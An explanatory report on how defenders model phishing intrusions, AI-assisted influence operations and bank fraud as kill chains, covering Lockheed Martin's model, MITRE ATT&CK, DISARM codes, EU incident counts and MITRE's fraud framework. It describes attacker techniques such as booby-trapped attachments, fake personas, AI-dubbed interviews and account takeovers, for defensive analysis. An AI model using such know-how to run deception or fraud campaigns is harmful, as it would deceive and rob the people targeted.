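# Modeling AI-enabled influence and fraud campaigns as kill chains

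## What is a kill chain?

A kill chain is a model of an attack as a sequence of stages, which defenders use to decide where to interrupt it. The term comes from the military. United States targeting doctrine divides a strike into six steps: find a target, fix its location, track it, pair it with a weapon, engage it and assess the result. The word "chain" fits because a failure at any step stops the process. For example, a force that can find a vehicle but cannot track it cannot strike it. The US Air Force used the six steps to look for such gaps in its surveillance.

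Defenders can also use such a sequence to find points where they could stop an attack. Researchers working on roadside bombs traced the bombers' steps from funding to explosion and looked for ways to intervene at each one. In 2011 Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer networks. Their paper, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, recounted this military history, split a computer intrusion into seven phases and listed what a defender could do in each.

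Analysts have since applied kill chains to campaigns that need not involve breaking into a computer. A campaign here is a coordinated series of actions towards one goal, and the operator is the person or group running it. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what an audience believes or does, such as running a few hundred fake accounts that pose as local voters. Online fraudsters seek money, mainly through social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up access, information or money. Both kinds of operator can use synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered.

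### One phishing campaign in seven phases

Hutchins and colleagues illustrated their model with a campaign against Lockheed Martin itself that used phishing, which is social engineering by electronic message. On 3 March 2009, the company's incident response team noticed a suspicious attachment to an email about an aerospace conference. The team analyzed the attachment and worked out what the operator had done and what the malware would have done next.

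1. Reconnaissance is research into targets. The operator had picked five employees, all of whom had received similar emails before, and had copied a genuine form from the website of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics to serve as bait.
2. Weaponization couples an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with a program for remote access, inside a file the victim is likely to open. The operator hid the genuine form and an installer in a booby-trapped PDF, both under a trivial encryption scheme.
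3. Delivery gets the file to the target. The operator sent it from a Yahoo account under the name of a real employee of the institute.
4. Exploitation sets off the operator's code. Opening the PDF would have triggered a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had documented on 19 February and did not patch until 10 March.
5. Installation gives the operator a lasting foothold. The code would have placed a backdoor in the Internet Explorer folder while showing the reader the genuine form.
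6. Command and control opens a channel between the victim's machine and the operator. The backdoor would have reported to a remote server through ordinary-looking web requests.
7. Actions on objectives are whatever the operator came for, typically the theft of data. This operator never got that far.

For each phase Hutchins and colleagues then asked which of six actions a defender could take. They borrowed the six from US military doctrine on information operations: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. In the exploitation phase, for instance, monitoring software on the machine detects the exploit, a patch denies it altogether, and a memory protection called data execution prevention disrupts it once it has started. The full matrix, with the abbreviations spelled out, looks like this:

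| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive | Destroy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall rules | | | | |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | | | | |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | In-line antivirus | Queuing | | |
| Exploitation | Host intrusion detection | Patch | Data execution prevention | | | |
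| Installation | Host intrusion detection | "chroot" jail | Antivirus | | | |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Network intrusion prevention | Tarpit | DNS redirect | |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | | | Quality of service | Honeypot | |

A tarpit is a server that answers so slowly that it ties up the malware's connection, a DNS redirect sends the malware's calls to an address the defender chooses, and a honeypot is a decoy system. The last column is empty, presumably because a private company has few lawful ways to destroy an intruder's equipment. A security team can fill in the grid for its own network and use the blanks to find gaps in its defenses.

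### Why repetition hurts the operator

The operator sent a second email the next day. It advertised a missile defence conference, went to different people and came through a different internet address, but it had the same sender, encryption key, exploit and installer. The defenders used those repeated features to block it. On 23 March a third email arrived from a new sender, with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup". It carried a PowerPoint file with a zero-day exploit, one that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it in May. The defenders still stopped the third email because it came through the same internet address as the second and contained the same encryption routine and an identical backdoor.

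Hutchins and colleagues' main argument is that an operator's persistence becomes a weakness. An operator who wants something in particular from one company will try repeatedly, and must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep the attempts affordable. Every reused piece is an indicator, their term for any piece of information that objectively describes an intrusion. Defenders who have collected indicators from all the phases can catch an attempt that is new in only one of them, so the operator must change everything at once, which is expensive. Hutchins and colleagues therefore deny that such operators have an inherent advantage over defenders.

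For the argument to hold, defenders have to do more than block and delete an email, because the attachment may hold a new exploit that will arrive by another route next month. They have to work out what the blocked attempt would have done, and update their defences faster than the operator changes tools. The evidence is also limited to one company's account of three emails, chosen to show the method working. It shows that reuse can reveal a zero-day, but not how often it does.

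### ATT&CK, a catalogue without an order

The other model that security teams commonly use is MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013 to record what intruders do once inside Windows networks. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under nine tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). Version 20, the current one, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks and cloud systems (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026).

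Three terms from ATT&CK recur in every later framework. A tactic is what the operator is trying to achieve at a step, a technique is how, and a procedure is the specific way an operator carried out a technique in one case. Getting into a network is a tactic, and phishing is a technique for it. One procedure used by the criminals behind the Royal ransomware was to email people a phone number and wait for them to call. Analysts often shorten the three terms to TTPs.

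ATT&CK also differs from the kill chain in having no sequence. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics are "unordered" and may not all occur in one intrusion, because operators change their goals during an operation. Strom and colleagues described tactics as "tags", and one technique can have several. MITRE builds ATT&CK mainly from public incident reports, so the catalogue leans towards behaviour that someone has detected and reported.

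MITRE ATT&CK's treatment of deception reflects the framework's origin in network defence. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) defines the technique by its purpose, gaining access to victims' systems, and covers both messages aimed at one person or firm and mass mailings. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), added in April 2026, is broader. It covers persuading users to reset passwords, approve payments or run commands, including through AI-enabled voice calls, and now includes impersonation of a trusted person as a sub-technique. MITRE files social engineering and impersonation under Stealth, the tactic of hiding from defenders, reasoning that an employee who willingly does what the operator asks leaves few technical traces.

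Two more MITRE techniques deal with AI directly. *Query Public AI Services* (2026) covers asking a chatbot to research targets, as the North Korean group Kimsuky did to find think tanks and experts to phish. *Generate Content* (2026) covers making text, audio, images or video for social engineering, fraud or "influence activities". In both entries, MITRE warns that preventive controls help little because the work happens outside the target organisation's view.

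ATT&CK covers influence operations only while the operator is preparing material. The last of its fifteen tactics is Impact, in which the operator tries to manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data. No tactic covers what readers come to believe. If a fake news site misleads voters without touching anyone's network, ATT&CK covers the writing of its articles but not their spread. Its coverage of fraud is slightly better. MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023), a single technique under Impact with no sub-techniques, covers ransomware, business email compromise (fraud by email in which the operator poses as, say, a supplier or an executive) and "pig butchering", in which a fraudster gains a victim's trust before taking their savings. MITRE notes in that entry that Kimsuky laundered the cryptocurrency it stole, but ATT&CK has no stage for laundering. Two later frameworks address what ATT&CK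 leaves out, DISARM for influence operations and MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework for fraud.

Even inside computer networks, an unordered list of techniques misses how an operator joins them together, which a kill chain models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts into version 18 of ATT&CK. Their employer, the AI company Anthropic, had banned the accounts for malicious cyber activity. All 13,873 observations fitted a category. Yet the espionage group that scored the maximum on their risk scale had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated medium. The group stood out because it used an AI agent that went from reconnaissance to exploitation to data theft and chose its next move along the way, and ATT&CK had no entry for that.

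### When is one break enough?

Hutchins and colleagues made the bold claim that in their model "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary," and the idea has lasted. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* still presents the model as a list of what adversaries "must complete", and Portland State University's *Adversary Models* teaches that disrupting any single link breaks the chain.

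Suppose a single attempt needs n steps. Let p₁ be the operator's probability of completing the first step, p₂ the probability of completing the second after completing the first, and so on. The attempt succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If a defender reduces any one of these probabilities to zero, the attempt cannot succeed, however skilled the operator is at the other steps. This assumes that the operator needs every step and that the defence blocks one of them completely.

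Most defences lower an attempt's chance of success but don't eliminate it. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds despite all defences. An operator who sends five emails will almost certainly fail. One who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one who makes ten thousand can expect ten successes. The operator in the Lockheed Martin case made few attempts, targeting a handful of chosen recipients because they wanted only that company. Mass phishing, and fraud in which any victim will do, rely on many attempts. A better filter still prevents harm from these campaigns, roughly in proportion to what it catches, but the operator can continue as long as the occasional success pays for all the failures.

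When a patient operator tries repeatedly, the phase at which defenders stop the attack can change from one attempt to the next. Hutchins and colleagues illustrated this with three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block delivery. In March the operator returns with the same exploit but new packaging and a new delivery route, which the earlier defences miss, so the defenders depend on a mitigation elsewhere in the chain. Hutchins and colleagues therefore urged defenders to cover as many phases as possible, since breaking the chain once stops a single attempt but stopping a campaign takes several breaks.

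The assumption that every step is necessary is weaker still. Strom and colleagues pointed out that an operator usually has several techniques for the same tactical goal, and that covering every technique in ATT&CK is unrealistic. A phishing operator can send an attachment, a link, a message on a social network or a phone number to call. A filter that catches every malicious attachment leaves the other routes open, so the step fails only if the defender closes them all. Analysts call it displacement when a blocked operator moves to another tool, platform, method or target.

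An operator can sometimes skip steps in the chain. In business email compromise, a fraudster posing as a supplier emails new bank details to an accounts clerk, who then sends a payment to that account. The fraudster needs no malware, backdoor or command channel, so even perfect patching and antivirus software would not break the chain. MITRE instead recommends limiting who can make sensitive transactions and approving payments through a channel other than email.

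Cheap content also weakens the argument from reuse, though unevenly. Defenders recognised the third email in 2009 partly by a repeated internet address, which Hutchins and colleagues classed as an atomic indicator, one that is meaningful by itself and cannot be broken down further. MITRE's entry on generated content advises defenders to design defences that do not rely on atomic indicators. If a new persona and message for every target costs an operator almost nothing, defenders learn little from one message that helps them detect the next. The operator still has to reuse whatever remains expensive, such as aged accounts, working phone lines or bank accounts that accept stolen money.

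When operators can easily repeat attempts or switch methods, defenders need to know which stage is the bottleneck. This is the stage that limits a campaign's output, so output rises only when that stage becomes easier. If an influence operation has a thousand finished articles and no readers, its bottleneck is reaching an audience, and a tool that writes another thousand articles will not help it.

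## How are influence operations divided into stages?

Influence operations target an audience rather than a single network, and their steps usually follow a less predictable order than those of a network intrusion. An operator can post before building a following, or lose one set of accounts and carry on with another. Starting in 2018, several groups tried to define the stages, hoping to find places where defenders could intervene. They disagreed about where the stages begin and end and how strict the order is.

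### The first models

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, based his stages on Operation Infektion, a Soviet campaign of the 1980s that spread the rumour that the United States had created HIV as a weapon. A New York Times video series had summarised the campaign in seven rules. Schneier updated them for social media and added an eighth, on building audiences. In his version, the operator finds divisions in a society, seeds distorted stories, bases them on a kernel of truth, builds audiences, conceals the source, cultivates sympathisers who repeat the stories, denies involvement and aims for long-term effects.

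Schneier proposed a defence for each step. For example, platforms should delete the accounts that build audiences, and governments should attribute operations quickly and publish the evidence, because operators can easily deny accusations based on secret evidence. Some defences, such as strengthening democratic institutions to counter the search for cracks, are not directed at the operator. Schneier also warned that the steps overlap and can happen out of order, so breaking one will not stop an operation. Concealment and denial last as long as the operation, so they are more like standing conditions than stages.

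Soon afterwards Clint Watts, a fellow at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, described seven stages that follow the operator's daily work more closely. In staging, the operator creates and maintains personas that look local. In reconnaissance and targeting, the operator studies an audience and sorts it into supporters, opponents and people who might change sides. In mimicry, which can take months, the personas repost the audience's favourite accounts and share its local news until they blend in. The operator places its own content only after this, then amplifies it with bots or friendly pundits and mobilises people to act, for example by attending a rally.

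Watts also noted that a single hacker can carry out a whole intrusion, but changing an audience's views takes scale and many skills. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory", ran an assembly line with separate units for articles, graphics and fake accounts. Watts saw a cheaper arrangement emerging, in which a small hub plans the campaign and buys each stage from a different contractor. Watts advised platforms to focus on identifying the operator when facing a permanent centre like this, and on disrupting the methods when facing a hub. More recent evidence supports the idea that operators rent stages. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), found one network of fake accounts on X amplifying both Spamouflage, a Chinese-aligned operation, and Overload, a Russian-aligned one, and inferred that different customers had hired the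 network.

In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, published RICHDATA, whose designers compared disinformation campaigns to digital marketing. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance. Operators study the environment and the audience they want to manipulate.
2. Infrastructure. They assemble the messengers, personas, accounts and groups that will carry their stories.
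3. Content. They produce a steady flow of posts, long articles, photos, memes and videos.
4. Deployment. They release this material online.
5. Amplification. They spread it with bots, social engineering and the platforms' own ranking algorithms.
6. Trolling. They engage individual users directly and at length.
7. Actualization. The campaign changes people's minds or moves them to act.

Neither Schneier nor Watts had made trolling a separate stage. It is probably the most labour-intensive of the seven stages, since one person can argue with only so many strangers. In a companion paper, CSET expected automated accounts to take over some of this work with messages tailored to each user. CSET also noted that in the actualization stage, a campaign with an organic following can become indistinguishable from a society's own debate. Deleting the operator's accounts at that point is too late to stop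 the campaign.

The three models line up roughly as follows.

| What the operator does | Schneier | Watts | RICHDATA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studies the audience | Find the cracks | Reconnaissance, targeting | Reconnaissance |
| Builds accounts and a following | Build audiences | Staging, mimicry | Infrastructure |
| Makes and publishes the message | Seed distortion, kernels of truth | Placement | Content, deployment |
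| Spreads it | Cultivate "useful idiots" | Amplification | Amplification |
| Argues with individuals | | | Trolling |
| Gets people to change their minds or act | | Mobilization | Actualization |
| Hides and persists | Conceal, deny, play the long game | | |

### DISARM

Meanwhile, volunteers had been building a catalogue of operator behaviour modelled on ATT&CK. According to CogSecCollab's *About the DISARM frameworks*, the Misinfosec working group of the Credibility Coalition started it in December 2018 and named it AMITT, for Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques. Volunteers used it during the Covid-19 pandemic, and NATO and the EU tried it out. MITRE and Florida International University produced an extended version called SP!CE. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMITT and SP!CE merged in 2022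 into DISARM, short for Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management. The non-profit DISARM Foundation maintains it.

DISARM uses tactics and techniques in the ATT&CK sense and groups them into four phases: Plan, Prepare, Execute and Assess. Version 1.6.1 has 16 tactics, 103 techniques and 288 sub-techniques, according to Debunk.org's guide *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*. Debunk.org is a Lithuanian group that investigates influence operations.

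| Phase | Tactics | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Plan strategy; plan objectives; target audience analysis | Choose the outcome and the people to reach |
| Prepare | Develop narratives; develop content; establish social assets; establish legitimacy; microtarget; select channels and affordances | Make the stories, the accounts and the false credentials, and pick platforms whose features suit them |
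| Execute | Conduct pump priming; deliver content; maximize exposure; drive online harms; drive offline activity; persist in the information environment | Try the message on a small scale, publish and spread it, harass opponents, bring people onto the streets, and survive takedowns |
| Assess | Assess effectiveness | Judge the results and plan the next operation |

In practice, analysts use DISARM's phases as a checklist, although they look like a kill chain. The framework's maintainers wrote that they created the phases "so we could check we didn't miss anything". The DISARM Foundation's *Report March 2026* (2026) likewise describes the framework as a common language and a list of harmful behaviours to look for.

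Every DISARM technique has a code. T0085 is Develop Text-Based Content, and its sub-technique T0085.001 is Develop AI-Generated Text. T0049 is flooding the information space, and T0017 covers appeals for donations. Analysts who write in different languages can use the same codes and count how often each one appears across cases. Under DISARM's definitions, however, a technique may serve several tactics, so a code does not always show why an operator used the technique.

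These techniques make up DISARM's Red framework. Blue is a list of 140 countermeasures that grew out of a volunteer workshop in 2019. One Blue entry, C00006 in the DISARM Project's data file, is a paid privacy option, such as letting people pay Facebook not to collect their data. It is labeled "Deny", one of the six defensive actions in Hutchins and colleagues' matrix, and its compilers noted that such schemes have sometimes failed. Blue also includes censorship, which DISARM's maintainers associate with authoritarian governments, and they advise using the list with caution. Investigators who report coding a case in DISARM nearly always mean that they used Red.

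### One operation in codes

Before Lithuania's 2024 presidential election, someone posing as a journalist from Meduza, a reputable Russian- and English-language news outlet, invited candidates to online interviews. The candidates spoke in Russian. The operators translated the interviews with AI, dubbed them into Lithuanian and posted them on the YouTube channel of Belarus-1, a Belarusian television station. Debunk.org, which attributed the operation to "Belarus-related entities", identified at least eleven DISARM techniques in it. Five of them cover most of the story:

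| What the investigators found | Technique | Tactic (phase) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false persona approached the candidates | T0128.001 Use Pseudonyms | Persist in the information environment (Execute) |
| The operators dubbed the interviews for Lithuanian viewers | T0072.001 Geographic Segmentation | Target audience analysis (Plan) |
| They manipulated the footage | T0087.002 Deceptively Edit Video (Cheap Fakes) | Develop content (Prepare) |
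| They made the candidates' words fit pro-Russian and anti-Western narratives | T0023 Distort Facts; T0023.001 Reframe Context | Develop content (Prepare) |

DISARM's phases do not follow the order of events. The false name came first in this case, but DISARM's designers filed pseudonyms under persistence because hiding who runs an asset helps it survive. To find where someone could have broken the chain, an analyst has to record dates as well as codes. Here, a candidate's office could have stopped the operation by calling Meduza to check the journalist's identity, but no code identifies that opportunity.

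Codes are more useful for comparing cases. Debunk.org also investigated Sprinter, a group of accounts on X that spread pro-Kremlin stories. Accounts that seemed to have vanished after suspension had changed their names (T0128.005). The investigators discovered this because X gives each account a permanent number, and they found only two numbers behind the various names. As in the Lockheed Martin case, the operator had reused something the defenders could recognise. The Sprinter and Lithuanian reports share the codes for distorting facts and geographic segmentation, although the operations ran on different platforms.

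Both reports also list T0090, Create Inauthentic Accounts, which is missing from version 1.6.1. The framework keeps changing. According to its code repository's log, mirrored by Hack Liberty, version 1.4 met requests from EEAS and from VIGINUM, France's agency against foreign digital interference. Version 1.5 added a phase from the ten-phase kill chain that Meta researchers had published for online operations. Comparing an old list of codes with a new one therefore requires checking their versions first.

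### The EU's incident counts

EEAS chose DISARM for its first report on what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference, or FIMI. In 2023 the EU and the United States agreed on a common standard that uses DISARM to name techniques, the STIX data format to exchange them, and the OpenCTI platform. DISARM's other users include the EU's cybersecurity agency, EU DisinfoLab and the Hybrid CoE, a European centre for countering hybrid threats.

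In 2025 EEAS detected 540 incidents and encoded them all in STIX. They involved about 10,500 websites and social media channels and about 43,000 pieces of content. EEAS attributed 29 per cent of the incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China. It did not attribute the other 65 per cent, though it saw signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese assets. It found AI techniques in 147 incidents, or 27 per cent, up from 41 in 2024.

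EEAS does not monitor every region or language, and it calls the data behind these figures a selective sample. Some 88 per cent of the content came from X, partly because researchers can collect data there more easily than on other large platforms. The drop from 750 incidents in the year to November 2023 to 540 is weak evidence of a decline because the sample is selective. The rise in AI use is steeper and harder to attribute to sampling, although some of it could come from analysts looking harder for AI.

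EEAS designed its own kill chain, the FIMI Deterrence Playbook, to help decide how to respond to operations. It starts earlier than the 2019 models, with resourcing and capability building, followed by acquiring assets, preparation, creating an identity, delivering content, and enabling longevity. EEAS then matches sanctions, law enforcement, platform regulation and public resilience to the phases where each could be effective. Starting with money and contractors makes sense if Watts is right that operators buy stages from suppliers, because one supplier may serve several operations.

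### Do analysts code the same case alike?

Debunk.org warns that two analysts can file the same behaviour under different techniques. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the published tests of DISARM don't measure it. Newman (2022), in *Foreign information manipulation and interference defence standards*, applied DISARM to Operation Ghostwriter, a campaign that spread forged stories in Poland and the Baltic states through hacked accounts and websites. Newman found the framework intuitive for newcomers and credible for specialists. The study checked it against usability and credibility criteria from the viewpoint of two imagined users, without comparing how real users coded the campaign.

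The nearest measurement of coder agreement comes from ATT&CK. For *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two researchers labelled sentences from 83 summaries of computer intrusions. Their average kappa across 114 techniques was 0.68. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. If pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By convention 0.68 is substantial, but 49 of the 114 techniques fell short of the researchers' own quality threshold of 0.7. Influence operations may well be harder to code, since the same post can be sincere or deceptive depending on who wrote it.

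Language models could in principle apply the codes more uniformly and much faster. Burghardt, Chen and Lerman (2024), in *Large Language Models Reveal Information Operation Goals, Tactics, and Narrative Frames*, had GPT-3.5 describe 126 known operations and found close but imperfect agreement with reference descriptions. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), from a neighbouring field, gives reason for caution, since the three models it tested performed inadequately on 350 full-length threat reports and were inconsistent. Much better models have appeared since.

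Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, had Claude Opus 4.5 run investigations itself on two datasets. One held X posts about Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident businessman whom state-backed accounts had attacked. The other held 595,814 Telegram comments from before and during Moldova's 2025 election, in which investigators had already marked 584 accounts as Russian bots. In each round, the model picked a DISARM technique, predicted what traces it would leave, and searched the data for them. A program then tested each resulting claim against the labels. A claim passed if the pattern had a statistically significant association with the fake accounts and an odds ratio of at least 3.

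Of 84 claims, 24 passed. Fourteen of the 28 rounds, nine of them on Telegram, produced at least one claim that passed. The work took about 35 minutes of model time and cost $11.40. The model found more than 30 likely bots in Moldova that the human investigators had missed, but it overlooked accounts that reposted the same material within minutes of each other, which is one of the clearest signs of coordination. Its best find on X, a burst of accounts created in August 2018, was 97 per cent accurate, but about 80 per cent of all the accounts in that dataset were fake.

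More important for DISARM, the labels recorded which accounts were fake, not which techniques they had used, so a claim could pass with the wrong code. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use DISARM as a list of things to look for, but it doesn't show whether two models, or a model and an analyst, would choose the same codes. Until someone measures that, small changes in how often a technique appears from one report to the next could come from differences between coders.

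### What a list of techniques leaves out

These models mostly describe what the sender does, but an operation works only if its audience responds. In *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media*, a paper from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Bergh (2020) criticizes discussions of state operations for dwelling on quantities, such as how many tweets bots sent, and neglecting how people behave on social media. Bergh's own kill chain consists of linked stages, each designed to get the audience to take some action. DISARM includes target audience analysis and assessment, but the operator performs both. An analyst could code every step of an operation correctly and still not know whether people believed it, or why.

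DISARM's focus on behaviour can be defended as a division of labour. Debunk.org uses DISARM only for the behaviour part of ABCDE, a framework that covers actor, behaviour, content, degree and effect. Other analysts use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation has spread. The focus is also practical, because a platform can remove accounts but not grievances. Watts showed, however, that a stage can also cover the audience. In that model, the signs of readiness for mobilization are ordinary users sharing the operator's content unprompted, repeating its phrases and adopting its hashtags. Using DISARM only for behaviour is reasonable for keeping records, but it works less well for finding what limits a campaign, because if the limit is attention, the evidence lies outside DISARM.

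How often a technique appears does not show how much priority defenders should give it. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues took 80 operations against elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024, which other researchers had coded in DISARM, and grouped the techniques into seven strategies. Releasing a narrative appeared in 97.5 per cent of the operations, and discrediting or harassing a target in 30 per cent. The first figure is almost true by definition, since an influence operation has to publish something. A defender who set priorities by frequency would concentrate on posting, where operators have the most substitutes.

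The same technique can also produce very different results. EEAS found that Doppelgänger and Storm-1516, two operations that serve Russian interests, both imitated the websites of real news organisations in 2025, so both would be given the same code for fake websites. Doppelgänger's cluster of sites was largely isolated, and its amplification inflated view counts without attracting genuine engagement. Storm-1516 also paid influencers, and it was the only operation of its kind that EEAS judged able to enter authentic public debate.

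Counting how often a technique appears is useful when it reveals something that many incidents depend on. Newman's table lists 15 Ghostwriter incidents aimed at Poland in 2020 and 2021, ten of which involved hacked social media accounts, including those of Polish politicians. Securing such accounts seems a better use of effort than rebutting each forged story, even though the operators carried out five of the incidents without them.

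### When is speech an attack?

The kill chain is a military concept that assumes an enemy, but most of what influence operators do is legal. EEAS defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour, and CSET listed how to separate harmful disinformation from protected speech among the field's unresolved problems. The worry is that officials with a catalogue of hostile techniques will see those techniques in lawful dissent.

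The usual answer is that analysts judge behaviour, not opinions. In the DISARM Foundation's *FAQs*, its staff explain that DISARM does not determine which content is disinformation, and that true information can be part of an influence campaign. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes manipulation from ordinary disagreement by coordination, concealment and intent. This approach protects people from being classed as operators merely for holding an unpopular or false opinion.

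It is also incomplete, because many of the behaviours are ordinary. Charities appeal for donations, parties divide voters by region, and dissidents use pseudonyms to stay out of prison, and DISARM has codes that fit all of these. The Lithuanian case is an attack because it involves deception, which an analyst has to establish before the codes are meaningful. Some early writers also extended their arguments from foreign operators to domestic ones. Schneier wanted the use of the same techniques by domestic politicians to become unacceptable, or at least damaging to them, but thought that limiting the reach of people who repeat propaganda did not require governments to regulate speech.

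The hardest cases are accounts with no known owner. EEAS mapped the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in its 2025 incidents, linking those that appeared in the same incidents. It classed 86 per cent of them as "state-aligned", meaning that it had not attributed them to a state. A sincere user who often shares the same stories as a fake account could end up beside it in such a map. The EU can impose sanctions only on people and organisations it can identify, and its member states must agree unanimously, which limits the damage of such a mistake. Platforms, however, can remove accounts on less evidence.

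Some operations, however, are themselves attacks on dissent. In one Spamouflage routine that EEAS describes, one group of accounts impersonates a Chinese dissident and posts false allegations, a second sends the posts to government bodies, and a third demands action against the dissident. Analysts who ignored this behaviour for fear of policing speech would leave the victim undefended. In both situations, the decision depends on evidence that someone is coordinating the accounts and hiding the coordination.

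## How is online fraud divided into stages?

A bank's cybersecurity staff see phishing sites and suspicious logins, while its fraud staff see strange payments, so the two teams may not realise they are looking at the same crime. In *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense*, Sundar (2025) blamed this partly on the lack of a detailed catalogue of fraud techniques comparable to ATT&CK, and announced that MITRE would build one. MITRE published it in April 2026 as the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), with contributions from Citi, JPMorganChase, Lloyds and others. The first release covers fraud as banks encounter it.

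### Seven tactics

Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)*, define seven tactics. Five have names that security teams know from ATT&CK: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Execution. The other two, Positioning and Monetization, are specific to fraud. Positioning covers what the fraudster does after getting in to make the theft possible, such as changing an account's settings. Monetization, or cash-out, is turning the proceeds into money the fraudster can keep. Fraud needs these extra stages because a fraudster who has someone's banking password has not yet made any money, whereas a spy has finished once the secret files are out. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026), in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3*, explain that ATT&CK lacks the steps in which criminals prepare accounts, manipulate transactions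 and extract value.

Both terms appear in FS-ISAC's *Leveling Up* (2025), a framework from the financial industry's body for sharing threat information, so MITRE did not invent them. The framework lists five phases (Recon, Initial Access, Positioning, Execution and Monetization) in the order an attack unfolds, as in a kill chain. Bergeron and colleagues warn that F3's tactics are not phases and that a fraud may skip some of them, so F3 is a catalogue like ATT&CK.

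### One account takeover

FS-ISAC describes a bank where criminals were taking over the accounts that corporate clients use to manage their cash. They attacked as many as ten times a day, and each success cost a client a six- or seven-figure sum. The fraud team could see new authorised users, changed contact details and wires to money mules (people who let criminals pass stolen money through their accounts), but not how the criminals got in.

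The fraud team therefore called in the cybersecurity team, and together they worked backwards through the phases, an approach FS-ISAC calls "looking left". They found no sign of a corrupt insider or a compromised supplier. A broad phishing campaign had led to phone calls aimed at particular clients, and malicious search engine advertisements were contributing to the takeovers. The table describes the case in F3 terms and marks technique names taken from FS-ISAC's list.

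| Tactic | The criminal's goal | At this bank | Technique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | Researched clients and phished widely | Phishing for Information |
| Resource Development | Obtain infrastructure, accounts or tools | Set up web domains and email | Acquire Infrastructure |
| Initial Access | Get a foothold | Got into clients' accounts | Account Takeover |
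| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Phoned clients under a false identity | Phone Number Spoofing, if they faked the number |
| Positioning | Prepare for the theft | Added authorised users and changed email addresses, phone numbers and passwords | Add authorized user; Change account information (FS-ISAC) |
| Execution | Start the fraudulent transaction | Withdrew the money | Bank account withdrawal (FS-ISAC) |
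| Monetization | Turn the proceeds into usable funds | Wired the money to mules at other banks | Wire (FS-ISAC) |

Arsen, a company that sells phishing simulations, says in its guide *What is Account Takeover?* that Account Takeover in F3 covers only financial accounts. It classifies hijacking a supplier's email account as Compromise Accounts, under Resource Development. The distinction makes sense because a hijacked bank account already holds the money, while a mailbox is a tool for a later fraud.

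The line between Execution and Monetization is harder to draw. FS-ISAC lists a bank transfer under both in this case, and the F3 definitions overlap because Execution includes starting unauthorised payments and Monetization includes moving funds out of compromised accounts. A useful test is whether the criminal can keep the money yet. If the mule's bank freezes the wire, the criminal has completed Execution but not Monetization.

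After the bank spent money countering the advertisements, it went eight months without a successful takeover by that group. The case shows how one team can supply information that another lacks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of stopping the advertisements, because the group may have turned to other banks and FS-ISAC picked the case to promote its own framework.

### What counts as a technique

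Bergeron and colleagues used four rules to decide what belongs in F3.

1. The bank must see the effects of a technique during the fraud.
2. The fraud must include a cyber-based technique, such as phishing or malware, so that analysts have digital traces to search for next time. Frauds that are purely physical, social or paper-based fall outside F3.
3. A technique describes what the criminal does. A tool is not a technique.
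4. When criminals do the same thing in several ways, the variants become sub-techniques. Create Fake Materials, for example, has the sub-techniques Fake Documents and Fake Website.

The rule about tools limits how well F3 can record the use of AI. If a fraudster clones an executive's voice, an analyst who follows the rule records an impersonation, whatever software produced the voice. Counting F3 techniques would show how common impersonation is, but not how much of it relies on AI. DISARM, by contrast, has a separate code for AI-generated text.

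MITRE combined four earlier frameworks, each built around the part of fraud its designers saw. FS-ISAC's working group started from an insurer's view and grew to more than 300 members, who listed over 200 techniques. The National Retail Federation, an American trade body, had a taxonomy for fraud against shops. The Singapore security company Group-IB supplied a library of techniques drawn from its investigations and work with banks. The payments company Stripe had FT3 (Fraud Tools, Tactics and Techniques). According to Team Cymru's *Fraud Intelligence at Stripe*, Stripe's analysts had been losing time working out what "fraud" meant in each case, and FT3 gave them separate names for different attacks.

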